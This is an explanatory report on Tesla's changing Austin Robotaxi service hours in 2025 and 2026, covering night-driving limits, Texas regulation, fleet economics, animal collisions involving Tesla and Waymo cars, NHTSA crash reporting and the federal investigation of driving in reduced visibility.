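# Tesla's October 2026 extension of Austin Robotaxi hours to 11 p.m. and the limits of night operation

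## What the Robotaxi service is and what limits its hours

At the start of October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, moving closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the main problem left to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*). By 18 October the service was closing at midnight, according to *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (DoNews, 2026), an automatically generated Chinese news flash.

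Tesla opened its Robotaxi service to riders in Austin in June 2025. In lowercase, "robotaxi" means any company's driverless taxi. Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the American leader in paid driverless rides. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by December 2026, compared with 10 million for Tesla's.

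### How a ride works

A rider signs in to the Robotaxi app and enters a destination inside the service area, where Tesla offers rides. The app shows a fare and a waiting time, and a car sets off once the rider confirms. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page, the car waits seven minutes at the pickup point, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. The rider checks the number plate, gets in, buckles up and taps "Start Ride". The service hours are the times when the app accepts ride requests.

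The Robotaxi service uses two kinds of car, the Model Y and the Cybercab. The Model Y is an SUV that Tesla also sells to the public. The Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and it has carried public riders in Austin since September 2026. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), its door opens when the car detects the phone of the person who ordered the ride and closes after the rider buckles the seat belt. To get out early, a rider can touch "Pull Over" on the screen or press a Stop button between the ceiling lights. The car then stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can, which may take a while on a highway.

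In mid-November 2026 Tesla had 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. These figures are an upper limit on the working fleet, because some registered cars may not have started carrying passengers. The register also does not show which city each car serves.

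Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) lists the trips a Model Y makes with no one aboard after a drop-off, which include driving to the next pickup, a parking lot, or a charging or cleaning station. A Cybercab may also roam its area while it waits for a booking, according to Tesla's equivalent document for that car, quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. Cars may therefore still be driving after the service closes to bookings. A car that drops off its last passenger after 11 p.m. still has to reach a charger or parking space in the dark.

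Tesla also has remote staff who can talk to riders through the cabin's microphone and speakers, unlock doors and lower windows. After a collision or a police stop, the self-driving mode switches off and stays off until one of them has reviewed the incident and restarted it. In a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating the industry's use of remote workers, Tesla wrote that its operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" when everything else has failed. TechSpot reported that an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph.

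Remote driving at two miles an hour, which is slower than a walk, can get a stuck car out of the road, but it can't save an animal that runs out in front of a moving one. Across the industry, remote staff more often give the driving system approvals or clarifications in confusing situations, according to Senator Markey's office. They also couldn't watch every car. Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often its staff step in.

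### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Tesla's driving software is called Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla sells it for customers' cars as "Supervised", which means the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human in the driver's seat watches the road and must be ready to take over. Driving is unsupervised when no human in the car has that responsibility.

The engineering body SAE International makes the same distinction with numbered levels. At Level 2 the human supervises throughout, while at Level 4 the system does all the driving within certain conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop on its own if something fails. Tesla describes the Robotaxi system as Level 4.

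Tesla warns in its manual for customers' cars, *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, that the self-driving features may not work as intended when visibility is poor, such as on poorly lit roads at night. A driver in one of those cars can watch the road and brake if the system misses something, but a driverless car has no one at the wheel to do this. The manual doesn't cover the Robotaxi fleet, which may run different software, so the warning is evidence of a general weakness in Tesla's approach, not a measurement of how Robotaxis perform.

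Tesla has carried paying riders both with and without a safety driver. In March 2026 its App Store description, which Appfelstrudel's *Tesla Robotaxi* page reproduces, offered driverless rides in parts of Austin and rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with a safety driver behind the wheel using FSD (Supervised). A late ride in the Bay Area would therefore be weak evidence that the cars can drive at night without supervision. Tesla's 10 million miles may also include supervised driving, but Kothari could not establish whether they do.

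### The operational design domain

Every self-driving system below Level 5, the level at which a car could drive anywhere a person could, has an operational design domain. Texas's 2025 law on automated vehicles, *S.B. No. 2807*, defines the term as the operating conditions for which a system is specifically designed, including surroundings, geography, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

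Operators often start with a narrow domain and widen it. Shortly before Tesla's launch, Fortune (2025) described the usual limits: no highways, an employee in the passenger or back seat, and rides for friends and family only. A closing time can also limit the domain. An operator that is satisfied with how its cars drive by day and in the evening, but has less experience of them on dark and nearly empty streets, can exclude the late hours and add them one at a time as it gathers evidence. Clock time only roughly tracks darkness, but a closing time is very easy to apply because the app just stops taking requests. A rule based on how well each street is lit would need a map of the street lamps.

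Tesla's responder plan does not list the closing time as an operating limit, though. In the version dated 27 April 2026, Tesla describes an operating domain that covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, in light and moderate rain, fog and snow, "at all times of day and night". It excludes off-road driving and extreme weather, such as flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. For the hours of service, the plan only refers readers to Tesla's website.

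On paper, the domain already included night, and Tesla added the closing time as a narrower limit. Musk's explanation could still be true, because a company can design a car to drive at night and still doubt that it handles very small animals well enough. The broad wording is also useful to the plan's readers, because a firefighter needs to know that an empty car may start moving at three in the morning. The plan covers only the Model Y, and Tesla wrote it months before the Cybercab took public riders.

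### Cameras, lidar and radar

A self-driving car's performance in the dark depends first on its sensors. A camera records colour and fine detail from the light that reaches it, and software has to work out distances from the picture. At night that light has to come from street lamps, headlights or the moon.

Lidar fires laser pulses and measures distance by timing their return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. It supplies its own light, so it doesn't need street lighting.

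Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of objects from the reflections. It also works in the dark, but it usually gives a much coarser outline than a camera or lidar.

Tesla's cars use cameras, but not lidar or radar, to perceive the road. They also have microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar.

### Who sets the closing time

Texas does not. Under the 2025 law a company that carries passengers commercially without a human driver needs an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, a requirement that became enforceable on 28 May 2026. The company's part consists mostly of promises. As Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page sets out, the applicant acknowledges in writing that each vehicle

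- can obey the traffic laws,
- has a recording device,
- has a driving system that complies with federal law,
- can reach a stable, stopped condition if that system fails,
- has a Texas title and registration, and
- has insurance.

The applicant must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the department has to approve it. The authorization costs nothing and does not expire.

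Tesla Robotaxi LLC, the subsidiary that runs the service, has held state authorization since 24 May 2026, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). The state does not approve individual models, so Tesla could add the Cybercab without seeking its approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, is separately investigating whether the car meets federal safety standards.

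The law's subchapter on automated vehicles does not restrict driving at night. It mentions time of day only in defining the operational design domain, and the application does not require a company to limit its hours. The law would also make a curfew hard to impose, because it bars cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles and state agencies from discriminating against them relative to other vehicles.

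When Texas drafted its automated vehicle rules in 2025, Austin asked for clarity on what companies must report to local authorities, including the parameters of their operational design domains, the conditions in which their vehicles are designed to drive themselves. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles answered in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that this was outside its rulemaking authority.

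Texas has one power it could use to limit a service's hours. If a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict its operation or suspend its authorization, after giving the company notice and time to fix the fault. The standard is met if the driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury as defined in the state's penal code. Department officials say they are unlikely to act on anything less. Killing a cat would probably not meet the standard, because it covers only harm to people.

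Nevada regulates driverless services differently from Texas. In August, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari for paid driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, subject to an operational design domain that the regulator approves. Such an approval could include limits on hours. In Texas, the operator sets the hours, and Tesla has chosen different hours in different cities. IT之家 reported that Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas began running around the clock on 11 November with no one in the driver's seat, under the same state law that applies in Austin.

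### Possible reasons for a closing time

Musk named one reason. An operator might have several, and more than one can apply at once.

- Perception. Cameras need light and contrast, and a grey animal on grey pavement under weak street lamps offers little of either, as Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, pointed out.
- Demand. Fewer people may want a ride in the small hours, in which case a car on the road earns less for the same running costs. In a city with a busy nightlife the pattern could reverse at weekends.
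- Charging. The cars are electric, and one whose battery is too low for another trip must charge before it takes a booking. A nightly closure lets much of the fleet charge together without turning riders away.
- Cleaning. No driver is there to notice a spill. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* page lists fees of $50 for moderate messes and $150 for severe ones, and each of those cars has to leave service until someone has cleaned it.
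- Remote staff. Texas requires each operator's emergency plan to explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating. Tesla already answers emergency crews' calls 24 hours a day, but later hours also mean more riders asking for help at night, and more field workers on call to attend a crash.

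## Service hours from the June 2025 launch to September 2026

Tesla changed the Austin closing time twice before October 2026. It moved closing from midnight to 2 a.m. in September 2025, then to 10 p.m. in August 2026, which made the service day two hours shorter than at launch. Over the same period, Tesla took its employees out of the cars.

| Starting | Service hours in Austin | Hours a day | Tesla employee in the car |
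|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | 6 a.m. to midnight | 18 | Safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| 13 September 2025 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 20 | Safety monitor, in the driver's seat on highways |
| 22 January 2026 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 20 | None in a few cars |
| 4 May 2026 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 20 | None in some cars, now in the evening too |
| 3 June 2026 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 20 | Driverless cars across the metropolitan area |
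| About 7 August 2026 | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 16 | Apparently none |

### Later hours with a monitor on board

Tesla launched the service on 22 June 2025 with safety monitors, employees who watched the driving from the front passenger seat, according to *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) by Basenor, a Tesla accessories seller that runs a news blog. The trade site CBT News reported that the service initially ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, so the cars drove after dark from the start, with monitors aboard. It added that Tesla might restrict rides in bad weather.

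The 2 a.m. closing time dates from the second weekend of September 2025. Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025) reported it for Austin on 13 September. Tesla made the same change in the San Francisco Bay Area, for which Notebookcheck cited a 13 September post from the company's Tesla_AI account. EVMagz dated the Bay Area announcement to Friday, 12 September, possibly because of a time zone difference.

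Notebookcheck took the extra two hours as a sign of growing confidence in the system, but Tesla still had an employee in every car in both Austin and the Bay Area. In the Bay Area, a safety driver sat at the wheel, as California's rules required. In Austin, the monitor rode in the passenger seat on city streets and moved to the driver's seat on highways, which Tesla had only recently opened to the service.

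### Taking the monitors out

Tesla began Robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that "a few" cars would run this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Robotaxi Tracker, a website that crowdsources data on the fleet, had counted at most eight such cars, and at least four of them had not been seen for 30 days, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

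Unsupervised cars also ran for much shorter hours than the app offered rides. Until 4 May 2026, unsupervised rides in Austin were available only in daylight and typically ended in mid-afternoon, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment*. A rider could get a car at 11 p.m. in March, but it would have had a safety monitor in it. On 4 May, Tesla started running unsupervised cars in the evening as well.

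EVwire (2026) reported that Tesla opened service in Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026 with a very small fleet and no monitors or other employees in the cars.

On 3 June Tesla's Robotaxi account announced "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area", as quoted in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). The area included the airport and suburbs such as Pflugerville and Manor. It is unclear from this wording whether every car was driverless by then, or how late the cars ran.

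On 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The claim was tentative, so some cars may still have carried a monitor.

### The cut to 10 p.m.

Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely, reported the earlier closing time on 7 August 2026. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026) covered the post and noted that Tesla had issued no formal statement explaining the change. A month later, 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese financial news site, listed the still unexplained loss of four hours among its reasons for caution about Tesla's plans.

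Some reports from late August describe the same hours as an extension. On 26 August Tesla announced improvements to the service, including a larger unsupervised fleet and software that sends cars to areas of predicted demand. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in 2026* (2026), in its account of the update, described the hours as "now extended to 6 AM–10 PM". *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted article on a German smart-home site, also described the hours as longer.

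Basenor's description of the hours as "extended" is wrong for Austin. The service had run until midnight at launch and until 2 a.m. for most of the following year, so a 10 p.m. closing time was not an extension. Less than three weeks earlier, Basenor had reported the same 16-hour day as a cut, and its later article does not quote Tesla as calling the hours longer. *«تسلا» تشغّل «روبوتاكسي» على مدار الساعة في أكتوبر* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper البيان, also described the September hours as shorter than the earlier schedule. "Extended" might be accurate for a city that had opened with a shorter day, perhaps one of the three in Florida, but Basenor does not name one.

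A chronology that mistakenly begins in late August shows Tesla steadily adding hours, but it omits the original midnight closing time, which was an hour later than the 11 p.m. closing time of October 2026.

#### Did the hours shrink because the monitors left?

Basenor argued on 7 August that Tesla had still been using monitored cars late at night, and that closing at 10 p.m. spared riders who expected a driverless car from getting one with an employee in it. Whole Mars Catalog had called that experience a "major buzzkill". Basenor first offered this explanation for the 10 p.m. closing as the most plausible one, but by 26 August it was presenting it as fact, citing unspecified "background research".

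It would make sense for a company to drop the hardest conditions, at least for a while, once no one in the car can step in, and the dates roughly fit. Bonk described the Austin fleet as apparently driverless 13 days after news of the cut in hours. Tesla's use of highways is similar. It opened them to the Austin service in 2025 with a monitor in the driver's seat, but a year later its driverless cars were avoiding them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, described a rider whose trip of about ten minutes took 70 because the Cybercab kept to surface streets.

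Other facts fit this explanation less well. Driverless cars began running across the metropolitan area on 3 June, but the closing time stayed at 2 a.m. for another two months. Schock also lists the Bay Area, where safety drivers were still at the wheel, among the places that closed at 10 p.m. Tesla may have wanted one schedule everywhere, as Basenor suggested, but in that case the cut in California was unrelated to removing safety drivers.

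Tesla cut its Austin hours in the same summer that it seems to have removed the last monitors from the cars, but none of these reports shows that one change caused the other. A record of Austin rides by hour for June and July 2026 would help considerably in determining whether they were connected. If driverless cars were carrying passengers at 1 a.m. that July, Tesla withdrew them from hours they had already been driving, which would suggest that something about those hours worried it. If only monitored cars ran that late, the driverless service lost no hours in August, and Tesla just stopped providing monitors for late-night rides.

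Tesla's executives sounded cautious on the July earnings call, shortly before the cut. Finance chief Vaibhav Taneja spoke of kinks "not just on the software front, but on the operations front" and wanted to sort them out in a small fleet before deploying many more cars, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Musk said Tesla wanted to grow as fast as possible "without harm to anyone". Neither remark was about closing times, and Taneja's is consistent with either a software or an operational reason for the cut.

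The cars still drove in the dark after the cut. The sun sets in Austin at about 8:20 p.m. in early August, which left more than an hour and a half of dusk or darkness before closing. By the end of September it sets at about 7:15 p.m., so with the same closing time the cars drove for about an hour longer after sunset each evening than in early August.

### The September forecast and v15

The Cybercab carried its first public riders in Austin on the evening of 3 September 2026. The next day, an X user asked for overnight Cybercab rides. Elluswamy replied that 24-hour service would come in the next month or so, once Tesla had merged the next technology planned for v15, the new generation of its driving software.

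Elluswamy did not name that piece. IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026) noted that the reply also did not specify which cities would come first, or whether the change would apply to the Cybercab, the Model Y or both. The reply was to a stranger on social media and included the words "or so", and 华尔街见闻 warned against treating it as a formal commitment. But according to 华尔街见闻, this was the first time Tesla had given a specific date for round-the-clock service.

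The reply is also the closest Tesla came before October to explaining the closing time. If all-night service had to wait for a software component, then Tesla itself judged that the software in its cars that September was not ready for the whole night. This is some evidence for a technical limit, but it doesn't explain why Tesla chose 10 p.m. when it had previously chosen 2 a.m.

Much of what Tesla has disclosed about v15 comes from the July call. The software is built around a neural network, whose parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. 华尔街见闻 reports that v15 has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion in v14. A network ten times larger can learn finer distinctions, such as those between a shadow and an object, if the training data contain enough examples. It also needs more computation for each decision, which the car's computer must finish quickly enough to drive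 in traffic. The parameter count alone is weak evidence of how well the system sees at night.

Tesla is developing v15 in about seven major parallel tracks, according to notes on the call from Dolphin Research, which writes for investors. Tesla had merged about 40% of this work into the software that the Robotaxi fleet was using. Three of seven tracks would be 43%, so the figure may mean three finished tracks, though it could also include partly merged ones. 华尔街见闻 reported that Tesla merges each track when it is mature enough, which lets the company improve the fleet's software before v15 is complete.

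The Robotaxis were therefore already running an early form of v15 in July, before Tesla cut the hours. This version was evidently not enough to keep the service open late, and Elluswamy's forecast depended on a part of v15 that was still to come.

The X user had asked about the Cybercab. According to Dolphin Research, it was to use the same v15 models as the Model Y, but its chassis was entirely new. Tesla was first collecting driving data with Cybercabs that it had fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. Software that was ready to drive a Model Y at night might therefore have needed more work before it could drive a Cybercab at night.

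### How many cars were running

Tesla had 420 Robotaxis on the Texas register in early September, 375 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs, according to 华尔街见闻. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026) reported that the number of Cybercabs had risen from seven to 45 in the last days of August.

Far fewer cars were carrying riders without supervision. 华尔街见闻 reported that about 200 cars were cleared for unsupervised driving, based on tracking data it attributed to CNBC. It also cited a community estimate that only about 85 cars were actively working nationwide. Crowd-sourced counts miss cars that no one reports, so 85 is probably too low. The figure of 200 may overstate daily service, because a cleared car can still spend the day parked.

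By either figure, the fleet had grown quickly. On the July call, an analyst had asked why it was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". On 23 August, Ro (2026) reported in *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* that the number of unsupervised cars in Texas had risen sharply after shrinking since the spring. Tesla shortened the cars' daily service hours that same month.

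### What the lost hours were worth

Cutting daily service from 20 hours to 16 meant 20% less time in which a car could take bookings. The hour Tesla added in October increased that time by about 6%, while extending service from 16 hours to 24 would increase it by 50%.

Service hours matter because much of a car's daily cost is the same however long it runs. If depreciation, insurance and other fixed costs came to an illustrative $48 a day, each hour of service would have to cover $3.00 of them in a 16-hour day, $2.40 in a 20-hour day and $2.00 in a 24-hour day.

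Going from 16 to 24 hours would increase a car's available time by less than 50%, because charging and cleaning would take up some of the extra hours. If they took three hours a day, the car would be available for 21 hours, or 31% more than 16. Lower demand could also limit the increase in rides. If the eight extra hours brought in half as many rides per hour as the rest of the day, 24-hour service would raise the number of rides by only 25%, even with no time lost to charging.

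Tesla would have added more capacity by running its idle cars than by opening all night. With 200 cars on a 16-hour day, it could offer 3,200 car-hours a day. Running those cars around the clock would raise that to 4,800 at most, but running all 420 registered cars for 16 hours would give 6,720.

The mileage figures also suggest that the cars could have driven for more hours each day. Dow (2026) noted in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor on the July call and 1 million about six weeks later. The cars therefore drove 620,000 miles in that period, or nearly 15,000 a day. That is about 74 miles per car per day for a fleet of 200, or about 174 for a fleet of 85. At an average of 20 mph, a car would cover those distances in roughly four to nine hours, well short of a 16-hour day. These figures are rough because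 the fleet was growing during those weeks.

Reuters reported that riders in Austin had sometimes waited more than 30 minutes for a car in June. Such waits are a reason to add cars at busy times, not to open at 3 a.m., which would not shorten them. Tesla was nevertheless preparing for night work. 华尔街见闻 reported that the company had begun charging Robotaxis at its public Supercharger stations at night, when demand from other drivers is lowest, and was building charging sites just for the fleet.

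## Animal collisions and the federal investigation of driving in poor visibility, 2024 to 2026

A Tesla Robotaxi hit a dog in Austin in the early afternoon in September 2025. Waymo cars hit at least two animals there at night that month, and in October a Waymo killed a well-known cat in San Francisco. NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's driving software handles glare, fog and dust. The collisions and the investigation are relevant to whether a Robotaxi can avoid a small animal in the dark, but neither is a direct test of it.

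### The dog in Austin

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a page on a website that tracks driverless fleets, reproduces the account Tesla gave NHTSA. At 1:08 p.m., in partly cloudy weather, a Model Y was approaching a green light in the centre lane of a three-lane street. A dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog kept running towards the car's lane, so the car slowed further and moved to the left of the lane. The dog then hit the bottom of the front right bumper, which pushed it into the path of a van. The dog reappeared behind the van, ran away from the street, then turned round and ran back towards it.

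The car was carrying a safety monitor and no passengers. Tesla did not say what happened to the dog. The entry for injuries is "No Injured Reported", which probably refers to people. The report lists the car's movement as "Stopped", but it also lists a speed of 27 mph, and according to the narrative the car was still moving forward after the impact.

If Tesla's account is right, the car detected the dog, because it slowed and steered before contact. This happened in daylight, and the car still failed to avoid the dog, which kept running towards it. At 27 mph a car travels 12 metres a second and needs roughly 10 metres to stop under hard braking, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage. Tesla did not say how far away the dog was when it first appeared, so it's hard to judge whether the car could have stopped in time.

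Tesla had marked the narrative as confidential, so for months Electrek could report little more than the time, the city and the word "Animal". In March 2026, Tesla filed readable versions of this and its other crash reports, 17 in all, after being the only operator of automated cars to redact every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

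### KitKat and two cases in Austin

A Waymo car ran over a cat outside Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, at about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025. The cat, a tabby named KitKat, lived at the shop. Three days later Waymo said that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

Two people who had just left a nearby bar gave Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, a different account. They said the cat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath it. He was heading for the sidewalk when the car pulled out and its right rear tyre ran over the back of his body. He crawled 10 to 12 feet to the sidewalk and died of his injuries.

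In December the shop's owner released security footage that supported the witnesses. According to Mission Local, it shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get him out, and the car left within seconds of her stepping back a couple of feet. It was night, but a still from the footage shows lights above a doorway beside the sidewalk. Waymo then said it had left the woman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame.

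Poor light doesn't explain this death well. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, which work in the dark, and the cat had been sitting in front of the car before he went under it. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it's out of sight. She thought a human driver who saw the cat go under the bumper would probably have waited.

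Cummings may be right about this case, but Waymo did not answer Mission Local's request for the car's own video. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the car never detected the cat or detected him and then lost track of him. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that the system "failed to detect the cat under the vehicle". That entry classifies press coverage, so it adds no evidence about the sensors. A driver who arrived after the cat had gone under the car might not have known the cat was there either, though seeing a woman reach under the front of the car would have strongly suggested that something was.

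Waymo's two Austin cases from September 2025 are closer to the situation that worries Tesla. At 11:34 p.m., a Waymo was driving east on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides when an animal, apparently a cat, came out from behind one of them. The front of the Waymo hit it, according to Waymo's report as reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. In the other case, at 2:45 a.m. on a similar street, a domestic animal came out from in front of a parked vehicle and the Waymo's front right tyre hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo reported that both animals were injured.

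Both collisions happened in Austin, where Tesla launched its Robotaxi service. The first happened at an hour when Tesla still operated until it cut its hours in August 2026, and the second happened after 2 a.m., Tesla's latest closing time that year. Waymo reported that in both cases a parked vehicle hid the animal until shortly before the impact. No sensor on the car can detect an animal through a parked van, so lidar would help only in the moment after the animal emerged. Better night vision would still matter if the animal was visible for a second or so before it reached the lane, but neither report includes how long it was in view. An operator can reduce the risk by driving more slowly past rows of parked cars.

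### What operators have to report

All three Austin collisions are public because an order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened the Robotaxi service. It covers crashes in which the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. Reporting requirements are stricter for cars that drive themselves (Level 3 and above) than for cars whose driver must supervise (Level 2).

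| Result of the crash | Level 3 to 5, such as a driverless Robotaxi | Level 2, such as a customer's car on FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| A person dies or goes to hospital, the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or an air bag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
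| Property damage up to $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved or the car hit another vehicle or an object | Monthly report | No report |
| No injury and no property damage | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. The monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month.

The order's definitions don't mention animals. The five-day rule for vulnerable road users applies only to people, so hitting a cat does not trigger it. But a pet can count as its owner's property, and Waymo filed both of its Austin cases under the rule for property damage. The $1,000 threshold rarely matters when a driverless car hits a pet, because the car is usually the only vehicle involved. A stray cat or a raccoon has no owner, so if the impact also leaves the car unmarked, the operator could reasonably conclude that there is no property damage to report.

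The reporting gap is much wider for customers' cars. When a Tesla on FSD (Supervised) kills a cat, nobody has to report it if no person is hurt and no air bag deploys. The same is true of Tesla's supervised Bay Area rides. Millions of Teslas can run this software, and people drive them at all hours, but the order collects almost no data on the animals they hit.

An operator also has to know about a collision before it can report it. The order defines notice broadly, to include complaints, news stories and the company's own data. But if an empty car runs over a kitten it never detected on a deserted street, the impact may be too light for the car to record as a crash, and there is no witness to complain. The failure Tesla says it is trying to prevent is therefore among the least likely to appear in the data.

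Tesla's crash reporting has had other problems. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of the company's reports because many concerned crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Senator Markey's office has pointed to crashes so severe that they destroy the car's communications equipment, so Tesla's automated reporting receives no data. Collisions with small animals go missing because the impacts are too minor.

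### Why the reports give no night-time crash rate

Tesla's 17 reports cover July 2025 to March 2026. EVwire puts the average speed at 5.9 mph and describes many of the crashes as minor, including several in which another road user hit a stationary Tesla. The dog collision was an outlier. *SGO Crash Reports*, Platform Aeronaut's list of filings, gives a speed of 6 mph for each of the two other crashes of Tesla's automated cars in Austin that September.

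The reports give the time of each incident, so readers can sort them into day and night. Calculating a crash rate for each period also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove in it. For example, if 4 of the 17 crashes had happened after dark and the cars drove 10% of their miles in the dark, the night crash rate would be 2.8 times the daytime rate. If they drove 30% of their miles in the dark, the night rate would be about 28% lower than the daytime rate.

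Tesla has published mileage totals for the fleet without splitting them by hour, and the reported totals are hard to reconcile. Electrek reported 250,000 miles from the launch to early November 2025. Fortune (2026) gave about 700,000 paid miles, which Electrek dated to the end of November in an article quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026). Both figures can't be right for the same fleet on those dates, because it would have had to drive about 450,000 miles in a few weeks. The larger figure may include the Bay Area or run to a later date.

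Electrek extrapolated from the 700,000 paid miles to about 800,000 by mid-January and divided by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles, which it said was worse than the rate for human drivers. The result depends heavily on which mileage figure is right, and it includes crashes that other people caused. Paid miles also leave out driving between riders, and the car that hit the dog was empty. A study of Waymo by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, quoted by a commenter on the same blog, found that Waymo's cars drove about 44% of their miles without a passenger.

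Waymo's defenders have pointed out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That comparison favours Waymo, but it too is weak because human drivers cover far more miles in the city than Waymo does.

Later filings look better for Tesla. According to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), Tesla reported two crashes of unsupervised cars from mid-June to mid-July 2026, both in Texas. In each, a human driver hit a stationary Model Y. EVwire also says that companies must report all crashes, but the order requires less than that. Driverless cars were running in the evening by then, so the month included some driving in the dark.

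A month without a reported animal strike is weak evidence of a low strike rate, because strikes are rare. If the driverless cars had covered 50,000 miles after dark without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 miles. At that rate, the cars would hit three animals on average over that distance, but about one time in twenty they would hit none by chance. A fleet driving 3,000 miles a night at the same rate would hit an animal roughly every six days. These mileages are illustrative. Tesla has the real ones and could publish miles and animal strikes by hour without revealing anything about how its software works.

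### NHTSA's reduced-visibility investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla on FSD had entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

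On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last investigative step in its process, as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains. A Bloomberg report in Transport Topics noted that this could be the basis for seeking a recall. The number of cars under investigation rose by a third to 3,203,754, at least partly because NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 model years. The number of crashes rose from four to nine, still with one death, and the agency said it would analyse six more recent incidents.

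NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect that its view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced software for this purpose, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. If the software detects that the cameras can no longer see well enough, it alerts the driver, who can then take over.

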